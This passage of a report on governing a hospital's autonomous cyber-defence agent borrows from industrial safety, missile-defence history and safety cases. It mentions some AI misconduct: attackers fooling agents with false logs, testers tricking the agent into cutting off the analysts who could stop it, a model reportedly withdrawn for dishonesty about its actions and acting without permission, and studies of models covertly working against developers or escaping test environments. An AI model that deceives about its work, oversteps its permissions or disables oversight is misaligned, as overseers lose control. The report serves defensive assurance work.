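Engineers work backwards from the harm to decide how reliable a safety function must be. Suppose a tank would burst about once in ten years without protection, and a burst once in 5,000 years is acceptable. The function may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. The figures in these plant examples are illustrative.

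The SIL applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the sensor fails one time in 200, the controller one in 5,000 and the valve one in 100, the chain fails about 1.5% of the time and reaches only SIL 1, although the controller alone would reach SIL 3. A defence agent's model is comparable to the controller. A better model won't help if the command to isolate a computer silently fails on one machine in 50.

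Testing matters because a valve can seize without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and engineers test the valve every T years, the chance that it is broken rises from zero after one test to about λT just before the next. On average it is

λT/2.

If the valve develops two hidden faults per 100 years and is tested yearly, it is broken 1% of the time on average. Testing every three months cuts that to 0.25%. The hospital should also isolate a spare computer every few weeks to check that the command still works, since a software update could disable it without triggering an alert.

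### What a false trip costs

A safety integrity level (SIL) doesn't limit false trips, which are shutdowns when nothing is wrong. A system could have a high SIL even if it shut the plant down every hour, so engineers set a separate limit on false trips.

A false trip stops production and can be dangerous, because restarting a plant is riskier than running it steadily. The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. That shutdown was not caused by a false trip, but every false trip also requires a restart.

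Plants can reduce both kinds of error by letting several detectors vote. Assume each detector misses 1% of real dangers, falsely trips 1% of the time, and fails independently of the others.

Two independent detectors might each miss 1% of dangers and give a false alarm 1% of the time. If either can shut the plant down, the system misses a danger only when both miss it, a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a false alarm from either one also shuts the plant down, so false trips rise to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If both detectors must agree, the system misses about 2% of dangers and false trips fall to 0.01%.

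With three detectors and a majority vote, the system misses a danger if at least two detectors miss it. The chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.01³. Together these come to about 0.03%, and the same calculation gives 0.03% for false trips.

Prices show which arrangement is worth buying. Suppose a real danger arises once in ten years and costs $500 million if the system misses it, while a false trip costs $2 million. If the 1% is the chance of a false trip per year, the expected yearly costs are:

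| Detectors needed to trip | Missed dangers | False trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 |
| Either of two | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Both of two | $995,000 | $200 | $995,200 |
| Any two of three | $15,000 | $600 | $15,600 |

The third detector saves about $29,000 a year compared with letting either of two detectors shut down the plant, so it's worth having if it costs less than that per year to run.

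The reduction in wrongful isolations can be larger for the hospital, because harmless events are so common there. If it has 1,000 harmless alerts a night, a single detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly isolate ten machines. Letting either of two detectors act would cause about 20 wrongful isolations a night, while requiring a majority of three would cause about one every three nights.

### Shared causes spoil the arithmetic

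These results depend on the detectors failing independently. The two frozen sensors on the Lufthansa Airbus failed together, and all three pressure sensors in a plant can be wrong together if a technician calibrates them with the same faulty instrument.

Suppose a tenth of each detector's errors come from a cause that affects all the detectors at once. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. Each detector still errs 1% of the time, but 0.1% of the time all the detectors err together, and no voting scheme can correct the error.

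| Detectors needed to trip | Missed, independent | False, independent | Missed, a tenth shared | False, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The majority vote now makes four times as many errors, and the hospital would have slightly more than one wrongful isolation a night. Adding a fourth or fifth detector of the same kind can't bring the rate below 0.1%.

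An attacker can look for a trick that works on every detector. If three agents use the same language model, one false log entry might fool all of them, and their vote would be no more reliable than one agent's judgement. The hospital would do better with one detector that watches network traffic, one that watches files on the server, and one that checks the supplier's maintenance schedule.

Voting rules also determine how many detectors an attacker has to defeat. If either of two detectors can trigger isolation, the attacker can get a healthy server disconnected by fooling one, but has to blind both to stay hidden. If both must agree, blinding one is enough to stay hidden. If two of three must agree, the attacker has to fool two to disconnect a healthy server or blind two to stay hidden.

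In 2017, intruders put malware later named Triton into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had three processors that checked each other's work, but the intruders could send the same malicious program to all three. They were caught because the processors failed a check against one another and the controllers shut the plant down. The redundancy helped, even though it was designed to handle broken parts rather than intruders.

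Plants can accept automatic shutdown because stopping is usually safe. For example, cutting the fuel to a burner puts it out. But some equipment has to keep running, such as a pump that cools a hot reactor. An office laptop can usually be stopped safely, like the burner, but the imaging server has to keep running, like the pump. Good voting reduces how often the agent stops the wrong server, but it doesn't make the stop any safer.

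### How the US military treats defensive weapons

Missile defence resembles cyber defence more closely than a refinery's shutdown system does, because it has a thinking opponent and very little time to respond. The United States Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop. They would be at level 4 on the hospital's scale, because they fire without waiting for a veto.

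New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems from this extra review, including those that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The 2023 version extended the exemption to systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. In each case, the system may select only objects such as missiles as targets, not people.

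The exempt systems still need legal review and realistic testing that considers how an enemy might interfere. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a system can't complete an attack within the limits of time and place its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for input.

The hospital could write a standing permission in the same form, which, like the exemption, should be narrow in purpose, place and target. For example, the agent may block connections at the hospital's own firewall without approval when malware is spreading faster than analysts can respond, provided that it never disconnects a device attached to a patient.

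The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not govern an American military cyber defence agent. It sets out who must review a weapon, but it also does not prove that an operator can stop one in time.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

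The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the system's broad criteria for such missiles. The battery sent a radio signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them too little practice in spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, which made it harder to check with headquarters. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

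The crew responded in time, unlike the slow reviewer people worry about, but their mistake was to approve the launch. The extra minute gave them no new information because all of it came from the system they were supposed to check. An analyst who sees only the agent's alert would be in the same position. The missing reply is also a reason for caution in cyber defence, because a server that doesn't answer the agent may have crashed rather than been taken over.

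The second shootdown came after commanders had become more cautious. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews were keeping their launchers on standby when a false missile track appeared. Headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The hospital could make the same mistake if its "heightened alert" button also raised the agent's autonomy level. Changing the level should require a separate command, named for what it does.

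The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles it faced, so switching it off would also have put people in danger. The board criticised the system's identification of friendly aircraft, the poor links between batteries and the largely automatic operation, and recommended giving operators more control.

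The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, roughly 4,500 for each missile engaged, and that many batteries could see the same aircraft. With so many flights, a battery was likely to hit a friendly aircraft even if classification errors were very rare. The hospital has the same base-rate problem with its alerts.

Victims of such errors have little chance in court. American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court applied this rule to an Iranian airliner that a US warship had shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The court also rejected claims against the companies that built the ship's defence system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Hospital patients harmed by a cyber-defence error shouldn't have to depend on a voluntary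 payment like this.

### The domains side by side

The table compares these cases with those from aviation and medicine. Machines have the most freedom where their action is brief or stopping is safe, and where the evidence is hard to fake. The hospital's agent has neither advantage when it isolates an imaging server. The hospital's patients are also in a worse position than victims of self-driving cars in Britain, where an insurer has to pay claims before anyone settles who was at fault.

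| Domain | Who may act | On what evidence | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance between airliners (TCAS) | The pilots, who follow the system even against a controller | Radio signals exchanged by both aircraft | Usually the airline first, which can claim from others |
| Ground collision avoidance in fighters (Auto GCAS) | The system, unless the pilot overrides it | The aircraft's predicted path and a terrain map | Mostly the government that owns the aircraft |
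| Boeing's original MCAS | The system, with an override that failed in practice | One sensor | Mostly Boeing |
| Implanted defibrillator | The device | Heart rhythm over several seconds | Often the patient, if American approval blocks the claim |
| Public defibrillator | A bystander, once the device allows a shock | Heart rhythm through two pads | Often the patient, because users are largely immune |
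| Eye diagnosis by IDx-DR | The system decides whether to refer; a specialist examines those referred | Photographs of the retina | The maker, by contract |
| Self-driving car under the British Acts | The car, within its authorised conditions | The car's own sensors | The insurer first, then anyone else liable |
| Driver assistance in *Benavides* | The car, while the driver supervises | The car's sensors and the driver's attention | Driver and maker by share, subject to appeal |
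| Industrial shutdown | The safety system | Often two detectors out of three | The plant's operator |
| Missile defence | The system or its crew, under a commander's rules | Radar tracks and identification signals | Governments, if they choose to |
| The hospital's defence agent | The agent or the analyst, depending on the action | Alerts, some of which an attacker can fake | Usually the hospital first, then the vendor up to the contract's cap |

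## Build a safety case for one class of action and try to break it

In several of these industries, anyone who wants to run a dangerous system must first write a safety case. The hospital can write one for its agent, starting with an action that looks easy to justify. This section uses the example of isolating a single office laptop without approval, which is level 4 on the hospital's scale.

### What a safety case contains

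*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the laptop, the objective is a claim about how rare and how brief wrongful isolations will be. The evidence might be several months of logs of what the agent would have done. The argument is the reason to believe those logs predict what the agent will do next. The scope is the set of laptops, the version of the agent and the conditions that the case covers.

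A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks, because it attaches evidence directly to that claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. A case based on a log of 30,000 correct decisions has the same gap unless it explains why next month's alerts will resemble last month's.

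A safety case should also list its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim could be false even if the evidence for it is accurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a similar case about cyber attacks and suggests one defeater, which is that part of the case considers only harms measured in money. The earlier estimate of $500 for a wrongly isolated laptop has the same weakness, because it would leave out harm to a patient if the person using the laptop was treating one.

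Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. A reader can follow the branches down from any claim to see what supports it.

### From nuclear plants to offshore platforms

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry followed after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that every operator write a safety case, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. A safety case requires an operator to find the dangers specific to its own platform, which it could overlook under the older rules even after installing all the required equipment.

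The hospital is in a similar position, since no regulator can tell it which of its laptops a ward secretly depends on. It should also start work on its safety case early. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. Safety engineers first remove a hazard if they can, then reduce the risk that is left, and finally have a named person accept what remains. The hospital could remove one hazard before testing anything by giving ward staff their own computers, so that they don't borrow office laptops to look after patients.

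### The laptop case

The main claim is that the agent may isolate one office laptop at a time without approval, because the remaining risk to patients and staff is as low as the hospital can reasonably make it. The case covers 3,000 laptops listed as office equipment and one version of the agent. It applies only while an analyst is on duty and allows at most three isolations an hour on any one floor. As before, the hospital's figures are illustrative.

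| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can isolate only listed laptops, within the hourly cap | Attempts to exceed the permission, all refused | The list is wrong |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its decisions are wrongful isolations | Shadow mode, with people checking the decisions | Future alerts will differ |
| At least 95% of wrongly isolated laptops work again within an hour | Rollback drills with real users | Users don't know whom to ring |
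| An outsider cannot make the agent isolate laptops at will | Adversarial tests by paid outsiders | The testers missed a trick that an attacker will find |
| An analyst can stop the agent within two minutes | Unannounced drills at night | The attack also disables whatever she needs to stop it |

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for making such cases for advanced AI, describes four categories of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause it, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The first is the strongest for the hospital, because an agent without permission to isolate a server can't do so however badly it reasons.

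The hospital can test that permission almost completely. An engineer uses the agent's account to ask the management system for a dry run of isolating each of the 8,000 computers. The system should accept 3,000 requests and refuse 5,000. This takes an afternoon, and the hospital can repeat it every night in case someone has changed a setting. For robots in nuclear plants, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly recommends limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology alongside them.

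Rollback drills need more repetition. In each drill, the hospital isolates a volunteer's laptop without warning and measures how long it takes until the volunteer is working normally again. If all 59 volunteers in 59 drills are working normally within an hour, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of users of such laptops would be too. The drills should include people working from home, because someone whose laptop has lost its connection may also have lost access to the internal phone directory.

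### How many decisions to check

Shadow mode is the trial proposed earlier, in which the agent runs on live data but nobody carries out its decisions. Let q be the true chance that any one decision is a wrongful isolation. If the decisions are independent, the chance of finding none in n decisions is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

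(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim fewer than 1 wrongful isolation in 10,000 decisions, the hospital needs about 30,000 independent decisions with no wrongful isolations. If one occurs, the number of decisions needed rises by more than half.

| Wrongful isolations found | 95% upper bound | Decisions needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
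|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The hospital should choose n before testing starts, or it will be tempted to stop when the results look good. If it corrects the agent after a mistake and wants to exclude that mistake, it has to restart the count from zero, because it is now testing a different agent.

Suppose the agent makes 250 decisions about laptops a day, or 30,000 in 120 days. In that time it proposes 12 isolations and leaves the laptop alone in every other case. People have to check only those 12 for wrongful isolations, although they should also check a sample of the other decisions for missed attacks. If all 12 prove right, the hospital can claim fewer than 1 wrongful isolation per 10,000 decisions.

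A vendor might describe the same record as "100% accurate isolations", which sounds better but rests on only 12 cases. With 95% confidence, the hospital could say only that fewer than about 22% of the agent's isolations are wrong. The safety case should give both the expected rate at which staff will lose a laptop for nothing and the share of isolations that could be wrong, which shows how far to trust the agent when it isolates a laptop.

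Insisting on 30,000 decisions may also be a mistake. Thirty days without a wrongful isolation would cover 7,500 decisions and support a claim that fewer than 1 in 2,500 decisions leads to one. At that rate, the hospital could have up to 37 wrongful isolations a year, compared with nine at 1 in 10,000. At $500 each, the extra 28 would cost $14,000. If the hospital waits another 90 days for the stronger claim, it can expect nine real infections in that time. The earlier example put the cost of delay at $50,000 per infection, or $450,000 in total, and even a tenth of that would be more than the waiting saved. The hospital would do better to claim 1 in 2,500, let the agent start, and keep counting its errors.

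### What the 3/n rule assumes

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that an argument may rely on a theory from outside the case, as long as the case shows that the theory is appropriate and correctly applied. The 3/n rule is such a theory. It assumes that the decisions are independent, the checkers notice every mistake, and q stays the same.

Office laptops run much the same programs, so their alerts aren't independent. If the 30,000 alerts come from 300 recurring causes, and the agent treats every alert from one cause alike, the hospital has tested only 300 decisions. The upper bound then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The hospital could detect this by grouping the alerts by cause before counting them.

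Checkers miss things too. If they recognise only 80% of wrongful isolations, the bound becomes 3.75/n, and the hospital needs 37,500 decisions.

Attackers weaken the inference more, because they can provoke isolations on purpose, and four months of ordinary nights may not include any such attempt. The hospital should therefore restrict the 1 in 10,000 claim to periods when nobody is trying to deceive the agent, and rely on adversarial tests for periods when someone is. Those tests don't produce a rate. If two skilled testers try to deceive the agent for ten days and fail, the hospital learns roughly how much effort an attack would take, but not how likely one is.

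The network also changes. When the hospital replaces its payroll software, the new installer may alter thousands of files in a minute, much as ransomware does. The old log contains no such event, so it can't show how the agent would react.

Model updates can reset the count. If the vendor supplies a new model every two months, no version reaches 30,000 decisions, and the most the hospital could claim for any version is about 1 in 5,000. The hospital also can't assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Maxwell Zeff's report in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions. GPT-6.1 Astra would also push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

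A partial solution is to replay the stored alerts through the new model and check every decision that differs from the old one. This might take a day instead of four months. But an agent also looks up information beyond the alert, and the new model may query a login record that the old one never retrieved and nobody kept.

Shadow mode has a similar gap, because the agent never sees the consequences of its own actions. Once isolated, a laptop stops sending security reports. The agent might treat the missing reports as a further sign of infection, and then isolate the next laptop whose reports are late. To find such feedback loops, the hospital needs a short live trial on a few dozen laptops after shadow mode.

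OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) finds that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence, and people who manage each change, and that autonomous AI challenges all three assumptions. The paper still counts safety cases among the most important tools for such systems, but says they should track changed assumptions and "invalidation events", meaning events that make the existing argument unsafe to rely on. In the laptop case, these would include a new model, a new source of alerts or a successful deception. The hospital should decide beforehand that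 any of these events returns the agent to level 2 until someone has reviewed the safety case.

### Breaking the laptop case

The hospital gives outside testers two weeks and a bonus for each flaw they find. They find the first in three days. They make both night analysts' laptops look infected, and the agent isolates them one after the other. Both laptops are on the office list and isolating them stays within the hourly cap, so the permission system allows it, and the analysts can no longer reach the console to stop the agent.

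Adversarial tests and stop drills had gone well when run separately, but the testers succeeded because one trick defeated two supporting claims at once. The hospital removes the analysts' laptops from the list and installs a separate terminal for stopping the agent.

The second flaw is in how the hospital names its computers, not in the AI. Technicians sometimes give a replacement computer the broken one's name, and for a few hours a pharmacy workstation has the name of an office laptop. The permission system checks the name and approves the command, which goes to the pharmacy. The dry run did not reveal this because it used the same names. The hospital then starts identifying computers by a code stored in their hardware.

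The testers then stop the agent's software on a laptop. Nobody notices for a day, because a stopped agent looks the same to the analyst as one with nothing to report. Kott warns that malware that expects a defence agent will try to find and destroy it. The agent therefore has to report every minute that it is running, and a missed report alerts the analyst.

Staff still lend office laptops to wards on busy nights, despite the rules, and no safeguard completely solves this problem. The hospital could show a message on an isolated laptop with a button that restores the connection for 15 minutes, but an intruder who controls the laptop could press it too. Requiring a staff card tap would stop a remote intruder but not a dishonest employee. The head of IT and the medical director accept the remaining risk in writing and set a date to review it.

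Even after these repairs, the hospital's safety case could be much less certain than each of the five well-supported claims it depends on. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

### What tests of defence agents have shown

The hospital would have less to prove if others had already tested agents like its own. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme is one of the more substantial attempts at such testing. According to Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body, funded the programme from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash, which led the research on concepts, says the programme produced the world's first demonstration of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military industrial control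 system. The programme also tried different degrees of autonomy with military users.

The defence company QinetiQ designed the programme's testing process and independently evaluated agents that three other companies had developed and trained. It tested the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then moved the best performer to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Both imitated a military communications network with ordinary users and two types of attacker.

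QinetiQ scored the agents by whether the network's users could still carry out their missions. It measured this with no attack and no defence, during attacks, and with an agent running but no attack. The last test matters most for the hospital because it reveals harm an agent does on a normal day.

Suppose the hospital runs the same comparison and counts the share of clinical tasks that staff finish on time:

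| | People defend alone | The agent helps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 96% |
| During an attack | 60% | 85% |

The agent raises the score by 25 percentage points during an attack and lowers it by two points the rest of the time. It improves the average only if the hospital is under attack more than about 7% of the time (2/27). Few hospitals are under attack that often, so the agent would do more harm than good unless it stayed inactive until an attack began.

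QinetiQ found that differences between the two environments affected the agents' behaviour, and concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. In 2023, CSET and CETaS had already said that a trustworthy agent must be able to work in networks unlike its training environment.

Neither company reports how often the agents helped or harmed, so the hospital can copy the method but can't cite a result. The other published tests, such as BlueSTAR's, don't include a rate of wrongful isolation either. QinetiQ also says that moving from demonstration to deployment still requires a framework for accepting agents into service.

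### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers have started to write safety cases for a different purpose. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the deployment of a finished model. A hospital therefore can't use them as evidence that an agent built on OpenAI's model is safe to run.

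It can borrow some of the procedure that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone else on the team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

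For the laptop case, a ward manager could write the dissent, since she knows which rules her staff ignore at night. The automatic pause would also suit the hospital. If no analyst opens the agent's report of an isolation within 15 minutes, the agent could drop to level 2 until one does.

The blogger thezvi praises the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of known risks. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. The hospital should do the same. If its agent asks to isolate a server and the permission system refuses, the first supporting claim has held, but the hospital has learnt that the agent will try to isolate servers without permission.

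By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was using teams of its strongest models to try to escape from its test environments. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes how one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo has split the question into four claims:

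- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo may publish its findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These limits make the published reports less convincing than they would be with full access. A hospital that hires testers should let them report directly to the board and agree in advance not to remove unfavourable findings.

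### Nimrod and the danger of paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. The review concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It also criticised QinetiQ, then the project's independent safety adviser, for approving work it should have questioned, so having an independent evaluator does not guarantee a sound safety case.

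Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, written and used by people who knew the aircraft, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Their own remedy for "paper safety" is to build the case from the hazards that engineers find and reduce throughout a system's life.

The hospital's safety case could fail as the Nimrod's did if the agent ran for a year without complaints and everyone stopped reading the log. One check is whether the case has changed anything. The laptop case led the hospital to remove the analysts' machines from the list and change how it identifies computers. A case that never led anyone to change a setting or refuse a permission would be suspect.

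Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a deeper objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little research on whether safety cases work better than other methods, so their long history is weak evidence that they prevent accidents.

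Paying testers for every flaw and asking a ward manager to write a dissent both follow Leveson's advice. They reduce the bias but don't remove it, because the head of IT still decides which objections have been answered and may have promised the board that the agent will be running by spring. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the agent should decide instead.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases make people reason worse, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply is convincing for well-made safety cases, but Greenblatt could point out that the Nimrod safety case was also supposed to be well made.

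### A safety case as evidence in court

Suppose the agent isolates an office laptop on which a doctor is reading an urgent scan, and the delay harms the patient. In a negligence claim in England, the hospital could use its safety case to show that it tested the agent, consulted clinicians and had reasons for choosing level 4. Without a safety case, its managers would have to give those reasons from memory, and the judge might suspect that they had thought of them afterwards.

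A safety case could help even more in a prosecution. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must protect people from risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and an accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. British courts generally accept that an employer can stop when a further precaution would cost grossly more than the risk justifies. Engineers use the same test when they reduce a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". A record of each precaution the hospital rejected, and why, would be direct evidence of whether it could reasonably have done more.

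But the patient's lawyers can usually obtain the safety case too. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow sought an internal report on the railway accident that killed her husband. The House of Lords ordered the board to hand it over, because preparing for litigation had not been the report's dominant purpose. A hospital that writes a safety case to decide how to run its agent could hardly claim that it wrote the document mainly to prepare for a lawsuit.

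The document would hurt the hospital most if it recorded a danger that nobody dealt with. If it listed wards borrowing office laptops as an open risk, and the hospital raised the agent to level 4 anyway, the patient could prove that the hospital knew of the risk. The document would also hurt the hospital if the hospital broke its own conditions, for example by running the agent at level 4 on a night with no analyst on duty.

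In the United States, a jury might add punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), jurors heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown weaknesses in the Pinto's fuel system and that Ford could have fixed them for a few dollars per car. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. An American hospital would face a similar argument if it priced the card reader at $40 a laptop in its safety case and rejected it without giving a reason.

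It is safer for the hospital to record an owner, a decision and a date for every doubt, and to switch the agent to a lower level while a serious doubt remains open. Some lawyers might advise it to write down as little as possible, but that would be poor advice, because the emails, test logs and vendor's warnings would still exist and the hospital would have no document to explain its decisions. No court seems to have ruled on a safety case for a defence agent, so nobody can say how much weight a judge would give one.

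## Set a ceiling for each class of action and revise it

A sound safety case for isolating office laptops shows that the evidence supports level 4. Before switching level 4 on, the hospital must still check that the law allows it and that the people accountable for the agent can intervene.

### The lowest of three limits

Each class of action has three separate limits:

- the highest level that the law, the hospital's contracts and its insurers permit
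- the highest level at which the people who answer for the action can oversee it
- the highest level that the safety case supports

The autonomy ceiling is the lowest of the three. This rule is the report's own synthesis of the earlier steps and does not appear in any law or standard.

Averaging the three limits would be misleading, because a high one can't make up for a low one. For example, a perfect test record doesn't make it lawful to log in to the dentist's server, and a supplier's written consent doesn't help a busy analyst answer the phone. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an example system that treats safety in a similar way. The system gives each agent a weighted score from five measures, but demotes the agent if safety alone falls too low, however good the other four are.

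An agent may have to operate below the ceiling. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates assurance from authority. Evidence may show that an agent would be safe at level 4, but someone with the authority to decide must still grant permission. Even then, the agent should act only on alerts whose probability of being real meets the threshold for immediate action.

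The rule also assumes that a lower level of autonomy is safer, which isn't true if nobody answers the agent's requests or the analyst approves them all. A hospital that finds either problem in its drills has to fix its human oversight, because lowering the assigned level won't help.

### When the law demands speed

Taking the lowest of three limits can only lower autonomy. A nervous manager could use the rule to keep every class of action at level 1, and a regulator might then punish the hospital for acting too late.

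This has happened to the outsourcing company Capita. An employee's computer downloaded a malicious file on 22 March 2023, according to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. A high-priority alert and some automated action followed within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the computer, against its own target of one hour. The intruder gained administrator rights, stole nearly a terabyte of data and deployed ransomware on 31 March.

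The regulator criticised the delay, the understaffed security centre, weak controls on administrators' accounts and too little testing. It did not say that Capita needed an autonomous agent. The case is evidence of a duty to act quickly but not to automate, because a person who approved the quarantine within the hour would have met the target.

A duty to use AI could still arise, since the UKJT accepts that not using it can be negligent. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that courts would look at professional guidance and at what competent colleagues do. As more hospitals let agents isolate laptops, a hospital that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it wasn't negligent.

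The hospital should therefore set a floor as well as a ceiling for each class of action. The floor is the lowest level of autonomy at which the hospital can still respond in time. Suppose it aims to isolate an infected laptop within 15 minutes, but in night drills the analysts approve the isolation in time in only 12 of 20 cases. Level 2, which requires their approval, is then too slow. The ceiling for laptops is level 4, so the hospital can give the agent more autonomy.

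The imaging server is a harder case. If its ceiling is level 2 and the analysts are too slow at that level, the floor is above the ceiling. If the hospital raised the level, it would risk a claim for carelessness rather than one for slowness. Instead, it has to change one of the facts behind the limits, for example by putting a third person on call or approving a milder step in advance.

### SecODD's envelope and control states

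Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow from self-driving cars to set limits on defence agents. Their name for the operating envelope is the Security Operational Design Domain. It has four dimensions:

envelope ⊆ assets × times × data × actions

In the formula, the envelope is a chosen set of combinations. If the hospital distinguishes four kinds of asset, three time windows, three levels of data sensitivity and six actions, it must permit or forbid each of 216 combinations. It might let the agent isolate laptops at other times and take other actions during maintenance, but forbid it to isolate laptops during maintenance.

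In the paper's example, a company lets its agent observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single computers, but never revoke everyone's credentials. If the agent has no current information about planned changes, it may only advise.

At any moment the agent is in one of four control states. Three of them correspond to tiers, which determine what the deployer owes.

| Control state | What the agent does | Tier and duties | Nearest hospital level |
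|---|---|---|---|
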